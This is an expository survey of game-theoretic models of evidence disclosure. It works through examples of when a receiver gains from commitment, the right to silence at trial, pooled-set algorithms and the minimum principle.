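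*Modeling skepticism* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides on Shin's model, points out that investors are skeptical even of good news. If a manager reports one success and nothing else, his firm would be worth $15 million if he were hiding nothing. But 60 per cent of such managers are hiding a failure, so investors pay only $12 million.

The sanitizing equilibrium is not quite truth-leaning. If a manager who knows of a single failure reported it, and investors took the report at face value, they would value his firm at $5 million, more than the $4 million he gets by staying silent. Shin's equilibrium deters him because investors would assume, after any reported failure, that every project not shown to have succeeded has failed. Hart and colleagues consider this belief "not very reasonable".

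They show, however, that a truth-leaning equilibrium always gives the same prices as the best rule. In this example, a manager who knows nothing stays silent, and one who knows of a single failure reports it. A manager who knows of two failures stays silent two-thirds of the time and reports only one failure the rest of the time. Of every 100 managers who know of no success, 40 stay silent, and 16 of these have firms worth $10 million. The other 60 report one failure, and 48 of these have firms worth $5 million. The firms in each group are worth $4 million on average, so investors pay the same after either message.

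The equivalence theorem therefore applies to Shin's prices. Even if shareholders could commit, for example through managers' contracts, they would not benefit from separating good firms from bad ones any further.

### Should courts draw conclusions from silence?

Hart and colleagues also apply their theorem to criminal trials. In the United States, the right to remain silent includes a ban on *adverse inferences*, so judges and juries may not treat a defendant's refusal to provide information as evidence against him. The ban is a form of receiver commitment. Without it, a court in a truth-leaning equilibrium would update on silence by Bayes' rule, and by the theorem the best rule would treat silence the same way. Hart and colleagues conclude that the law should allow adverse inferences.

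This conclusion is about the accuracy of the court's decisions, and a ban could make them less accurate but still help innocent people. Suppose the dean had to treat silence as if it revealed nothing. She would pay a silent professor 60 instead of 50, and her expected loss in the first example would rise from 150 to 225. But a professor who really had no evidence would be paid exactly what he was worth.

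Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, argue that innocent suspects can benefit from the right even if they never use it. Jeremy Bentham had objected that only the guilty want it, because innocent people are eager to explain themselves. Seidmann and Stein agree that the innocent speak, but argue that without the right, guilty suspects would speak too, because silence would lead to conviction. They would tell lies that sound like the truth, so juries would have less reason to believe innocent suspects who cannot prove their stories. With the right, guilty suspects can stay silent, which makes the suspects who do speak more credible.

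In one example, a witness saw the suspect once, either at the crime or on one of three innocent occasions (at a café, a shop or a bus stop). The witness never lies, but he may be unable to tell one innocent occasion from the crime. If the suspect is guilty, the witness confuses the crime with the café with probability 5/12, and with the shop or the bus stop with probability 7/24 each. If the suspect is innocent, the probability that the witness confuses the occasion with the crime is likewise 5/12 for the café and 7/24 for the shop or the bus stop, and otherwise the witness clears him. The suspect must speak before he knows what the witness will report. The jury regards a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so it convicts when the probability of guilt is above 90 per cent.

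Suppose there are 1,280 suspects, of whom 960 are guilty. The witness saw 80 of the innocent suspects at the café, 120 at the shop and 120 at the bus stop. Without a right to silence, three-quarters of the guilty claim to have been at the café, and the rest claim to have been at the shop or the bus stop. When a suspect says he was at the café and the witness cannot rule out the crime, the probability of guilt is exactly 90 per cent. The jury is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and in equilibrium it acquits 70 per cent of the time. In all, it acquits 280 guilty suspects and convicts ten innocent ones, all of whom were at the café.

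With a right to silence, all the guilty stay silent. The jury knows that anyone who speaks is innocent, so it convicts no innocent suspects. It must judge silent suspects on the witness's report alone. It convicts them if the witness confuses the crime with the café, because the probability of guilt is then 92 per cent, without treating silence as evidence. If he confuses it with either of the other places, the probability is only 89 per cent, so the jury acquits. It therefore acquits 560 guilty suspects, twice as many as before.

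The right to silence prevents ten wrongful convictions but causes 280 more wrongful acquittals, or 28 for each wrongful conviction prevented. The jury considers a wrongful conviction only nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so it does worse overall with the right. Seidmann (2005), in *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, found that the right can reduce wrongful convictions of suspects who tell the truth. According to Leshem (2009), in *The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent*, Seidmann also pointed out that the right makes the jury's decisions less accurate by preventing it from using relevant information. Mialon (2005), in *An Economic Theory of the Fifth Amendment*, found that the right can improve welfare only if juries are unduly biased against defendants.

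The benefit to the innocent also depends on the strength of the other evidence. In Seidmann and Stein's example, the innocent benefit only if that evidence puts the probability of guilt between about 69 and 77 per cent. Below this range, the jury would acquit the innocent anyway, and only the guilty gain. Above it, the jury would convict silent suspects whatever the witness reported, so the guilty do not use the right to silence.

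On accuracy, Seidmann's result agrees with Hart and colleagues' conclusion, but the equivalence theorem does not cover his setting. The theorem is about hard evidence, and a suspect's story is cheap talk that the court may later find to be false. In *Custodial Interrogations*, Ispano and Vida (2020) show that commitment can be valuable when suspects can lie and the police have evidence of their own. In their model, only guilty suspects stay silent, at least in the equilibria they find most plausible, so releasing a silent suspect because the other evidence is weak is always a mistake after the fact. But if suspects know that silence alone will not lead to prosecution, the guilty have less need to lie, and prosecution decisions can become more accurate overall.

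Ispano and Vida's result supports a compromise close to English law's. Since 1994, English courts have been able to draw adverse inferences from silence in some circumstances, but they cannot convict on those inferences alone.

Seidmann and Stein also cite studies of police interviews at the same eight stations before and after the English reform. The share of suspects who answered no questions fell from 10 to 6 per cent, and the share who refused to answer some questions fell from 13 to 10 per cent. The confession rate did not change significantly. This fits their prediction that without the right to silence, guilty suspects would switch from silence to false denials instead of confessing. But the studies did not establish that the additional statements were false, and Seidmann and Stein acknowledge that other factors may have contributed to the decline in silence.

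Some suspects still remained silent after the reform. Leshem's explanation is that innocent people may also prefer silence if they fear that other evidence will wrongly contradict a true story. In his model, the right to silence helps them directly by giving them a safer alternative to speaking.

Bibas objects that 80 to 90 per cent of suspects talk to the police despite their right to remain silent, whereas Seidmann and Stein's theory predicts that rational guilty suspects will use that right. If most guilty suspects talk, the right does much less to make honest suspects credible.

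## Which assumptions does the equivalence need?

The equivalence theorem assumes that every type of professor wants the highest salary he can get. Hart and colleagues show how commitment becomes valuable when one type does not. In their example, half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60. The other half have a rejection letter and are worth 30. This second group wants a salary as close to 50 as possible, perhaps because a higher one brings duties they dislike, so their utility from a salary x is −(x − 50)².

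Without commitment, the dean cannot get anyone to show a letter. At least half of the professors who show nothing have no evidence, so she pays anyone who shows nothing between 45 and 60. A professor with a rejection prefers any salary in that range to the 30 he would get for showing his letter. Everyone therefore earns 45, which is 15 too little for professors without evidence and 15 too much for those with a rejection.

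Suppose the dean instead commits to paying 30 for a rejection letter and 75 for silence. Professors with rejections show their letters, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean pays them what they are worth and overpays only the others, again by 15. Her expected loss falls from 225 to 112.5. She could not do this without commitment, because she would know that a silent professor was worth 60 and would pay him that.

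The dean can reduce her loss further, to 25, by paying 35 for a letter and 65 for silence. Hart and colleagues name two other pairs as optimal, 30 with 70 and 40 with 60. These do equally well if she cares about the size of her error rather than its square.

### When can commitment help at all?

At salaries of 35 and 65, a professor with a rejection is indifferent between showing his letter and hiding it, but the dean cares which he does. Lipman presents a theorem, from his work with Ben-Porath and Dekel, which implies that commitment can help only in cases like this.

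Suppose each side has finitely many strategies, and let V\* be the most the receiver can get by committing to a rule, which may use lotteries. If some optimal rule gives the receiver V\* for every best reply the sender has to it, then the game without commitment has a Nash equilibrium that also gives her V\*.

The proof starts from such a rule and restricts the sender to his best replies to it, while the receiver can choose any strategy. This restricted game has an equilibrium. If the optimal rule is a best reply to the sender's strategy in that equilibrium, the rule and that strategy form an equilibrium of the full game, and the receiver gets V\*.

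If the optimal rule is not a best reply to the sender's strategy, the receiver's strategy in the restricted game does strictly better against him. She could then commit to playing that strategy with a tiny probability and the optimal rule otherwise. The sender would have no reason to change his reply. Replies that did worse against the optimal rule would still do worse, and among those that did equally well against it, his does best against the new mixture. The receiver would therefore get more than V\*, which is impossible.

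The condition holds when there are only two actions, because all of a type's best replies give him the same chance of the action he prefers. It also holds when an optimal rule uses no lotteries and each type's utility either always rises or always falls with the receiver's action, because each type then gets the same action from all his best replies. Some types may want a high action while others want a low one. The condition can fail for the professor with a rejection because his utility rises and then falls, so two different salaries can be equally good for him.

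### The same ranking with different intensities

Hart and colleagues note that only the sender's ranking of rewards matters in their theorem, since the receiver chooses a definite reward for each message. If the receiver can use lotteries, the strength of each type's preferences between rewards also matters.

In the earlier example, a firm with a senior and a junior post gets 1 for a right placement, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no offer. Suppose half the applicants suit each post, nobody has any evidence, and all applicants rank the offers as before. If the firm must attach a definite offer to each message, everyone asks for the best offer available, so the firm gets 0 whether or not it can commit.

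Now suppose the junior post is worth 90 per cent as much as the senior one to applicants who suit the junior post, but only 10 per cent as much to the others. The firm could commit to offering a choice between the junior post for certain and a 90 per cent chance of the senior post. Applicants who suit the junior post are willing to take it, while the others prefer the gamble. The firm's average payoff rises to 0.95. Without commitment, the firm would give the senior post to anyone who chose the gamble, so everyone would choose it.

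### A sender who also wants to inform

Many advisers care about the facts as well as the decision. In *Communicating with Anecdotes*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) study such a sender, for example a politician who tells an investor about the economy. The state of the economy is a number θ. The investor's ideal action is θ + M_R and the politician would like her to choose θ + M_S, where M_R and M_S are known personal leanings. Each loses the square of the distance between the investor's action and their own ideal. The politician has n anecdotes, each equal to θ plus independent noise, and can pass on only one. The investor knows nothing else about θ.

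Suppose M_S is larger than M_R, so the politician picks anecdotes that are too favorable. The investor knows how far they exceed the truth on average and subtracts that amount, so the politician cannot mislead her on average. But if he takes her correction as given, he gains by picking a slightly more favorable anecdote. She corrects for that too, which gives him a reason to pick an even more favorable one.

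The process stops only where anecdotes are scarce. In equilibrium, the politician aims at a target above the truth and sends the anecdote nearest to it, which on average falls short of the target by M_S − M_R. If he has many anecdotes, gaps that large occur only far from the truth. Haghtalab and colleagues find that he essentially sends his highest or lowest anecdote, even though he very probably has one that would reveal θ almost exactly.

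The investor's expected loss equals the variance of the anecdote she receives. Extreme anecdotes are less precise, which hurts the politician too. When extreme anecdotes are fairly common, the investor may prefer a like-minded politician who has one anecdote to an expert who has many.

Haghtalab and colleagues study commitment by the sender. With commitment, he would send the most informative anecdote however far apart the two leanings were. Their results on best replies also imply that commitment by the receiver can help. Suppose the investor promises to take the anecdote at face value and add the politician's leaning, M_S, instead of her own, M_R. He then has no reason to exaggerate, so he sends the anecdote closest to his own estimate of θ. If the noise is symmetric, her action is too high by M_S − M_R on average, but she gets a much more precise report. The promise is worthwhile for her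 if (M_S − M_R)² is smaller than the variance it removes.

### When a type cannot tell the whole truth

Hart and colleagues also give small examples in which the sender wants the highest reward whatever his type, but another assumption fails. In the first, three equally likely types are worth 0, 2 and 4, and the receiver's loss is the square of her error. The type worth 0 can show only document A, and the type worth 2 only document B. The type worth 4 has both but can show only one, so he cannot tell the whole truth, which violates reflexivity.

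If he shows B, the receiver pays 3 for B and 0 for A, and her expected loss is 2/3, the lowest she can achieve even with commitment. In another equilibrium he shows A, the receiver pays 2 for either document, and her expected loss is 8/3. A preference for telling the whole truth cannot rule out this second equilibrium, because the only type with a choice of documents has no way to do so.

Time limits create the same difficulty in practice. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) describes a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a seller can prove the quality of only one of a product's attributes. The product's value to the buyer is the number of good attributes. In one equilibrium, the seller shows a randomly chosen good attribute. In another, he shows the first good one on the list, and the buyer infers that the earlier ones are bad.

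Suppose there are two attributes, each good half the time, and the buyer wants to estimate the value as closely as possible. In the first equilibrium, she estimates 4/3 after seeing any good attribute, and her expected squared error is 1/6. In the second, she estimates 1.5 if the seller shows the first attribute and 1 if he shows the second, and the error falls to 1/8. She could not improve on this by committing, but she might commit to make sure they play this equilibrium.

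### When passing for others is not transitive

Suppose the types worth 0, 2 and 4 can each tell the whole truth. The type worth 0 can also pass for the type worth 4, and the type worth 4 can pass for the type worth 2. But the type worth 0 cannot pass for the type worth 2, so transitivity fails.

The receiver's best rule is to pay 3 to anyone who presents himself as the type worth 2 and nothing to anyone else. The types worth 2 and 4 then both earn 3, and her loss is 2/3. But this outcome is incompatible with the tie-breaking and face-value conditions. The worthless type earns 0 whatever he does, so under the tie-breaking condition he tells the truth, and nobody presents himself as the type worth 4. Under the face-value condition, the receiver would then pay 4 for that message, and both types who could send it would do so.

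In the only equilibrium that satisfies both conditions, the worthless type passes for the type worth 4, everyone earns 2, and the loss is 8/3. The best rule's outcome is still an equilibrium if the receiver assumes that anyone who unexpectedly claims to be worth 4 is worthless. Here too, commitment helps the receiver only by determining which equilibrium they play. Hart and colleagues add that the two conditions are no longer equivalent to their original definition, which is based on small bonuses for honesty and permits both outcomes.

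### When the receiver's payoff has two peaks

The receiver can do better with commitment than in any equilibrium if the receiver's payoff is not single-peaked. Another of Hart and colleagues' examples has two equally likely types, and type 1 can pass for type 2 but not the other way round. The table shows the receiver's payoff from three possible rewards, and the payoff is linear between them.

| Reward | Payoff from type 1 | Payoff from type 2 |
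|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 3 |

When the sender is type 2, a reward of 0 is nearly as good for the receiver as her ideal reward of 2. She can therefore commit to giving 0 to anyone who claims to be type 2 and 1 to anyone who proves he is type 1. Type 1 then proves his type, and her average payoff is 1. Without commitment, she would rather give 2 to anyone who claims to be type 2, even if every type 1 does so too. Both types then get 2, and her average payoff is 0.5.

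If the sender is indifferent to risk, the receiver can do even better by committing to toss a coin between 0 and 2 for anyone who claims to be type 2. Type 1 is still willing to take the certain 1, and the receiver's average payoff rises to 1.25. As Lipman's theorem requires, the receiver's best rule leaves type 1 indifferent between two choices that matter to the receiver.

Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example in which the receiver's payoff has one peak when she knows the sender's type but many when she does not. The types are numbered from 1 to 1,000. Type 1,000 is twice as likely as any other type but cannot prove anything, while every other type can prove its number. The sender wants the receiver to choose as high a number as possible. The receiver gets 1 if she chooses the sender's exact number and 0 otherwise.

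Without commitment, she chooses 1,000 after silence, since that is always the most likely number. Everyone therefore stays silent, and she is right with probability 2/1,001. If she commits to choosing 0 after silence, everyone who can prove his number does so, and she is right with probability 999/1,001.

This threat does not help a receiver who minimizes her squared error, because choosing 0 for type 1,000 would be a huge error. Raising her response to silence to 1 makes that error slightly smaller without losing her any information. Raising it further leads some low types to hide their numbers, but at first the error this adds is smaller than the reduction for type 1,000. She should stop at about 61.76, the average for type 1,000 and types 1 to 61, who all stay silent. This is exactly how she would respond without commitment.

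### When there are only a few actions

A truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist if the receiver has only finitely many actions. Suppose an aircraft design is good or bad with equal probability. If it is good, the manufacturer has no evidence. If it is bad, the manufacturer has evidence of this with probability two-thirds, and can show or hide it. A regulator should approve the design only if the probability that it is good is at least two-thirds.

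No equilibrium satisfies the tie-breaking condition. If a silent manufacturer has any chance of approval, every manufacturer with bad evidence hides it. A silent manufacturer's design is then good with probability 1/2, so the regulator should reject it. But if she always rejects silent manufacturers' designs, manufacturers with bad evidence gain nothing by hiding it, and the condition requires them to show it. A silent manufacturer's design would then be good with probability 3/4, so she should approve it.

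The definition based on small bonuses for honesty does select an equilibrium here, in which a quarter of the manufacturers with bad evidence hide it. The regulator is then indifferent between approving and rejecting a silent manufacturer's design, but always rejects it. This equilibrium is fragile because all the manufacturers with bad evidence would hide it if there were even a slight chance that she would approve.

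One way to restore existence is to add small random changes to the regulator's payoffs, which only she can observe. The manufacturer then doesn't know her exact threshold, so any improvement in her opinion raises the chance of approval. A truth-leaning equilibrium now exists, and its limit as the random changes shrink to zero is a *purifiable truthful equilibrium*. In the example, every manufacturer with bad evidence hides it, and the regulator rejects every design.

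Such an equilibrium always exists when the state is either good or bad and becoming more confident that it is good never leads the receiver to choose a lower action. No other perfect Bayesian equilibrium is better for the receiver, and she cannot do better by committing to a definite action for each message. If she has three or more actions, committing to a lottery over them can still help, as it did for the firm with two posts to fill.

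### Several senders

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, show that commitment can also be unnecessary when several senders compete. For example, a dean may have one job slot to give to a department and be unable to charge for it. Every department wants the slot and privately knows how much its candidate would be worth to her.

The equilibrium can be found by imagining a separate game between the dean and each department. In each game, the dean tries to estimate the value of the department's candidate, and the department wants her estimate to be high. Each department then uses its strategy from that game in the real competition. The dean gives the slot to the department whose candidate she estimates most highly, so each department still wants her estimate of its candidate to be as high as possible, whatever the others do.

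Suppose each of two departments has a candidate worth 10, 20 or 30, with equal probability. The first department can prove its candidate's value half the time, and the second can do so nine times in ten. As with the workers in Dye's model, the dean estimates a candidate's value at 17.5 if the first department stays silent and 12.5 if the second does. The first department therefore gets the slot unless the second proves a value of 20 or 30. In that case, the slot goes to whichever department proves the higher value. The dean favors the first department, although its candidates are no better on average, because its silence is weaker evidence of a low value.

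Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal even for a dean who can commit, and that lotteries would not help her. She faces, roughly, a separate one-sender problem with each department, because each department's best strategy does not depend on the others. The result also covers a government deciding whether to build something that some people want and others oppose. Each person can prove facts only about himself, and he must be able to show all his evidence.

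Senders who know the same facts can also make commitment unnecessary by checking one another. In an example that the 2025 survey adapts from Lipman and Seppi, one lawyer wants a judge to award high damages and the other wants them low. Both know the true amount. The second lawyer can disprove any one wrong amount but can prove nothing else. The first lawyer names an amount, and the judge accepts it unless the second lawyer disproves it. If that happens, the judge accepts the second lawyer's figure instead. The first lawyer cannot gain by exaggerating, because the second would disprove the claim and name a lower figure. The judge therefore learns the true amount without any commitment.

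### Random, costly and noisy evidence

In Dye's model, chance decides who has proof, but each sender knows whether he has it. A worker with proof and an equally good worker without it therefore count as two different types, and the equivalence theorem applies. This means the employer who paid $17.50 to workers who stayed silent could not have done better by publishing a binding wage schedule.

Commitment can become valuable if evidence is costly to present, as in a model by Verrecchia that accountants use widely. Suppose half of all workers are worth $30 an hour and half $10, and proof costs a worker the equivalent of $22 an hour. Without commitment, a $30 worker who proved their value would keep only $8, so nobody offers proof and everyone earns $20. The employer's expected squared error is 100. If she commits to paying $32 for proof of high value and $10 for silence, the $30 workers are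 willing to prove their value, and her expected squared error falls to 2.

It can also be valuable if the sender does not know what his evidence will show. Suppose instead that the same workers can take a free test and the employer sees the result. The $30 workers always pass. The $10 workers pass half the time and do not know in advance whether they will pass. Each worker wants the highest expected wage.

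Without commitment, the employer pays $10 to anyone who fails the test, since only a worker worth $10 can fail. Such a worker would get no more by refusing the test and admitting what he is worth, so he loses nothing by taking it. In the best equilibrium, everyone takes the test, and those who pass earn about $23.33. The employer's loss is about 67.

With commitment, she can pay $28 to anyone who passes, nothing to anyone who fails and $14 to anyone who declines the test. A $10 worker expects $14 either way, so he is willing to decline, while the $30 workers take the test and pass. Her loss falls to 10. The threat to pay nothing deters him from taking the test only because she has committed to it. Otherwise, she would pay a worker who failed the $10 he is worth.

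If workers could instead take the test privately and then choose whether to show the result, they would know what evidence they had. Commitment would again not help the employer, and her loss would be about 67 either way. Commitment also would not help with the original test if she could only hire or reject, because a $10 worker could then get the job half the time by taking the test, and no threat could make him accept a smaller chance.

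## Which types end up treated alike, and what action do they get?

Where the equivalence theorem applies, each type's reward is the same in every truth-leaning equilibrium and under the receiver's best rule. Hart and colleagues calculated these rewards in small examples but, as Jiang notes in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, did not characterize them in general. Glazer and Rubinstein, and later Sher, had found methods for a receiver who can only accept or reject. Shin's model of sanitizing managers was easy to analyze because each project result was either good or bad, so a manager could decide whether to reveal each result separately.

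A prosecutor with several kinds of evidence usually cannot decide this way, because whether a witness statement helps him depends on what else the jury will suspect him of hiding once he shows it. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) solves the problem for any finite evidence order, using the same model as Hart and colleagues.

### From groups to actions

In any equilibrium, the types that receive the same action form a *pooled set*. If the receiver's loss is the square of her error, that action is the average value of the types in the set. We can therefore calculate every type's reward from the pooled sets, without working out which messages the types send.

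This is useful because the messages can be complicated. In an earlier example, a worthless type imitated types worth 2 and 3 with unequal probabilities. The three types form a single pooled set, so averaging their values gives their common reward of 5/3 without working out those probabilities. Rappoport proves that the types in each set his method finds can always divide themselves among messages so that every message they use earns the set's average value.

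A type who can imitate another type cannot receive a lower action than that type, but many arrangements satisfy this constraint. Suppose three equally likely types are worth 0, 10 and −5. The type worth −5 can imitate either of the others, and the type worth 10 can imitate the type worth 0. In one perfect Bayesian equilibrium, all three present themselves as the type worth 0 and receive 5/3, because the receiver would attribute any other message to the type worth −5. In the receiver-optimal equilibrium, the type worth 0 receives 0 and the other two receive 2.5.

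### The condition for a pooled set

Rappoport identifies the receiver-optimal equilibrium using *lower contour subsets*. A lower contour subset of a set is a part whose members cannot imitate any type in the rest of the set. In the receiver-optimal equilibrium, every lower contour subset of a pooled set has a value at least as high as that of the whole set. Rappoport calls a set with this property *downward biased*.

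The converse also holds. If every set in an arrangement is downward biased and no type receives less than another type it can imitate, then the arrangement is the receiver-optimal equilibrium. No other arrangement meets both requirements.

The set of all three types above fails the test, because the type worth 0 cannot pass for the others and is worth less than the average of 5/3. The set of the types worth 10 and −5 passes the test. The type worth 10 cannot pass for the type worth −5, but he is worth more than their average of 2.5.

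An earlier draft, Rappoport (2018), *Evidence and Skepticism in Verifiable Disclosure Games*, illustrates the condition with an entrepreneur who tests new software and reports to an investor. She provides funding equal to the product's expected value. Four outcomes are equally likely:

- The test produces no usable evidence, and the product is worth 3.
- Users write good reviews, and it is worth 5.
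- Reviews show that only scientists can use the software, and it is worth 0.
- Reviews show the same problem, but the engineers write a tutorial that partly solves it, and the product is worth 1.

The entrepreneur can always claim that the test produced nothing. If he has a tutorial, he can leave it out and show only the bad reviews, but showing the tutorial also reveals the problem.

A sender with good reviews shows them and receives 5. The other three types claim to have no evidence and receive 4/3. This pooled set has two smaller lower contour subsets. One contains only the type with no evidence, worth 3. The other adds the type with bad reviews and no tutorial, which brings the average to 1.5. Both values exceed 4/3, so the condition holds.

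Within this set, a type with more evidence can still have a higher value. For example, the type with a tutorial has more evidence than the type with only bad reviews and is worth more. The condition allows this because it concerns averages that start from the bottom of the evidence order.

### Why the receiver cannot split the set

Suppose the investor tried to pay different amounts to the three types who claim to have no evidence. Anyone in the lowest-paid group who could imitate a better-paid type would do so, so that group must contain only types who can't, which makes it a lower contour subset. But every such subset is worth at least as much as the whole set, so she doesn't want to pay it the least. In this example, she could pay the type with no evidence less than the other two, but he is the most valuable of the three.

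Rappoport shows that the receiver does no better by combining some members of one pooled set with some members of another. Within each original set, the lower actions would again have to go to lower contour subsets, which on average deserve at least the set's common action. The higher actions would go to the types above them, who on average deserve no more than the common action. The receiver therefore does better by giving everyone in the set the same action.

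### Removing the lowest group first

The condition leads to a procedure for finding all the pooled sets:

1. Among the lower contour subsets of all the types, find the one with the lowest value. If several tie, combine them.
2. Make this a pooled set and remove its members.
3. Repeat with the remaining types until none are left.

Each set the procedure chooses is downward biased. Any lower contour subset of the chosen set is also a lower contour subset of all the types still present, so if it had a lower value, the procedure would have chosen it instead.

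The resulting actions also give no type a reason to imitate one in another set. A type can only imitate types in sets removed before its own, and it would lose by doing so, because each set has a higher value than the one removed before it. If a set's value were not higher, combining it with the previous set would have given a value at least as low as the previous set's, and the procedure would have removed the two together.

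In the dean's second example, the procedure takes only two steps. The lower contour subset with the lowest value consists of professors with no evidence and those with only a rejection letter, who are worth 50 on average. After we remove them, the subset with the lowest value is everyone with an acceptance, who are worth 90 on average. The values 50 and 90 are the equilibrium salaries found earlier.

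With finitely many types, we can also find the same pooled sets by repeatedly removing the upper contour subset with the highest value. An *upper contour subset* of the remaining types includes every remaining type that can imitate any of its members.

### Two witnesses to one crime

Rappoport applies the procedure to a prosecutor who wants a juror to think his case is as strong as possible. Someone committed a crime between 8 and 11 in the morning. Witness A was at the scene only at about 8, and witness B only at about 11. Each may report seeing the defendant commit the crime (+) or not seeing it (−). Investigators can look for B only if A has made a usable statement.

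The seven equally likely types are no evidence, A+, A−, A+B+, A+B−, A−B+ and A−B−. A prosecutor with two statements can hide B's statement or both, but he cannot show B's without A's.

The case is worth 0.5 with no evidence and 0.6 with A+ alone. It is strongest when exactly one of two witnesses saw the crime. If both say they saw it, the case is worth 0, because they place the crime at different times and the court dismisses the case. A− and A−B− are worth 0.4 on average, with A− worth more than A−B−.

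Every type can claim to have no evidence, so every lower contour subset includes the type that has none. There are 25 such subsets, but we need to compare only four. A+B− and A−B+ would raise the average, and we can leave them out because no other type can imitate them. If we include A+, adding A+B+ lowers the average. If we include A−, we should likewise consider adding A−B−.

| Lower contour subset | Average value |
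|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.5 |
| No evidence, A−, A−B− | 0.433 |
| No evidence, A−, A−B−, A+, A+B+ | 0.38 |
| No evidence, A+, A+B+ | 0.367 |

The pooled set that receives the lowest action therefore consists of no evidence, A+ and A+B+. Among the remaining types, A−B− shows only its A− evidence, so it is treated like A− and both receive 0.4. A+B− and A−B+ show all their evidence and receive their full values.

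A prosecutor whose only witness saw the crime thus does worse than one whose only witness did not see it. This happens because a prosecutor with two contradictory witnesses would also like to show A+. If the juror valued A+ at 0.6, that prosecutor would always show it and hide B's statement, and the average value of the cases in which A+ is shown would then be only 0.3.

The pooled sets determine the actions but not always the messages. In the equilibrium that Rappoport describes, all three types in the lowest-paid set claim to have no evidence. If a prosecutor unexpectedly showed A+, the juror would have to suspect that he was hiding B's statement. In the truth-leaning equilibrium, a prosecutor who has only A+ shows it. One with A+B+ shows A+ with probability 7/11 and claims to have no evidence with probability 4/11. The two messages are then equally good for him:

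0.6/(1 + 7/11) = 0.5/(1 + 4/11) = 11/30, or about 0.367.

Jiang shows how to construct truth-leaning strategies from the pooled sets more generally, with types worth less than their set's action imitating the others.

### A formula for a single type

Rappoport also gives a formula for one type's action that does not require finding the pooled sets first. Let D be a lower contour subset of all the types and U an upper contour subset. Write V(D ∩ U) for the value of the types that belong to both. Then type t receives

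the minimum over all D containing t of [the maximum over all U containing t of V(D ∩ U)].

The choice of U determines which types t joins among those with less evidence. He imitates them to get a higher action, so the formula takes a maximum over U. The choice of D determines which types with more evidence join him. They join when they are worth less than the action they would get, which lowers his action, so the formula takes a minimum over D.

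For the prosecutor with A+, suppose D contains only the type with no evidence and the type with A+. The best U leaves out the type with no evidence and gives 0.6. If D also contains the type with A+B+, leaving out the type with no evidence gives 0.3 and including it gives 0.367, so the maximum falls to 0.367. No other D gives a lower maximum, so the prosecutor receives 0.367.

The proof of the formula starts with the pooled sets. Let D contain every type whose action is no higher than t's. Any U then selects an upper part of each pooled set in D, and the condition implies that an upper part is worth no more than its whole set, so the value of D ∩ U cannot exceed t's action. Now let U contain every type whose action is no lower than t's. Any D then selects a lower part of each pooled set in U, so the value of D ∩ U cannot fall below t's action. The order in which we maximize over U and minimize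 over D therefore doesn't change the answer.

Rappoport extends the formula to populations in which some senders always tell the whole truth. Suppose half of the entrepreneurs with each test result are honest. Honest ones with bad reviews receive 0, or 1 if they also have a tutorial, because only honest entrepreneurs show bad reviews. The investor still cannot distinguish honest entrepreneurs with no evidence from strategic ones who claim to have none. But a smaller share of those who claim this are now hiding something, so she pays them 7/4 instead of 4/3. In general, an honest sender receives the lower of his own value and what a strategic sender with the same evidence receives.

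### The minimum principle

In Dye's model, each type with evidence can imitate only the type with none. Any group that includes the type with no evidence is therefore a lower contour subset, and the algorithm begins by finding the such group with the lowest value. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer had already established this result, the *minimum principle*, in a 2011 paper about when firms release news. Acharya summarizes that paper in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*. Kremer (2023), in *Disclosing a Random Walk*, also credits the principle to a 2009 paper by Cheynel.

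In the earlier example of 60 workers, half of whom could prove their value, the equilibrium wage for silence was $17.50. Any other silent group that included everyone without proof would have had a higher average value.

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, state the principle as

v\* = the minimum over all cutoffs c of E[v | the sender has no evidence, or v ≤ c].

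In equilibrium, everyone who hides evidence is worth no more than the silent group's average. Removing someone worth less than that average would raise it, and so would adding someone worth more. This is similar to the way a firm's marginal cost equals its average cost where average cost is lowest.

They describe the principle as a broad generalization of unraveling, because in both cases the receiver interprets silence in the worst possible way. In Dye's model, where some silent senders have no evidence to disclose, the worst interpretation is the lowest average that any disclosure strategy could produce.

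*Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) extends the principle to any group of uninformed senders and any group who could disclose. In one example, values in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average would be 0.5 if everyone stayed silent. If the groups are equally large, the average among silent senders falls to about 0.41 in equilibrium, because those who can prove a higher value do so.

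Evidence with several dimensions further limits how pessimistic the receiver's interpretation can be. In Dye's model, any type with evidence can join the silent group without bringing in another type. But A+B+ cannot be in the group that gets the lowest action unless A+ is too, because otherwise a prosecutor with A+B+ would pass for A+ and get a higher action. The juror must therefore average the worthless case with one worth 0.6. This is why Rappoport's version takes the minimum over lower contour subsets rather than over every group that includes the type with no evidence.

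### When there could always be more evidence

Rappoport's method assumes a finite number of types, but sometimes the receiver cannot set any limit on how much the sender may be hiding. Jiang gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors. Its manager then shows investors some of the fund's past returns. They do not know when trading began, so however long the record is, he may have left out earlier losses.

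Jiang proves that the same condition identifies the pooled sets when there are infinitely many types, provided that there is no infinite sequence of types, each with less evidence than the one before. In a simple example, the state is good or bad with equal probability, and the receiver's action is her estimate of the chance that it is good. The sender has an amount of evidence e, which is a whole number from zero up, and he can show all of it or any smaller amount. In either state, he has no evidence with probability 1/2. For e of 1 or more, the probability of having exactly e is 1/2^(e + 1) in the good state and 1/3^e in the bad state.

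One piece of evidence lowers the chance of the good state from 1/2 to 3/7. Two pieces raise it to 9/17 and three to 27/43, and it approaches 1 as the amount grows. Every lower contour subset consists of all the amounts up to some number. The subset containing zero and one has the lowest value, 9/19. After we remove zero and one, each larger amount forms a pooled set by itself, so a sender with two or more pieces shows them all.

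Working from the top would fail here because the procedure has to start with the upper contour subset that has the highest value, and there isn't one. An upper contour subset consists of all amounts from some number upwards, and its value keeps rising as that number increases.

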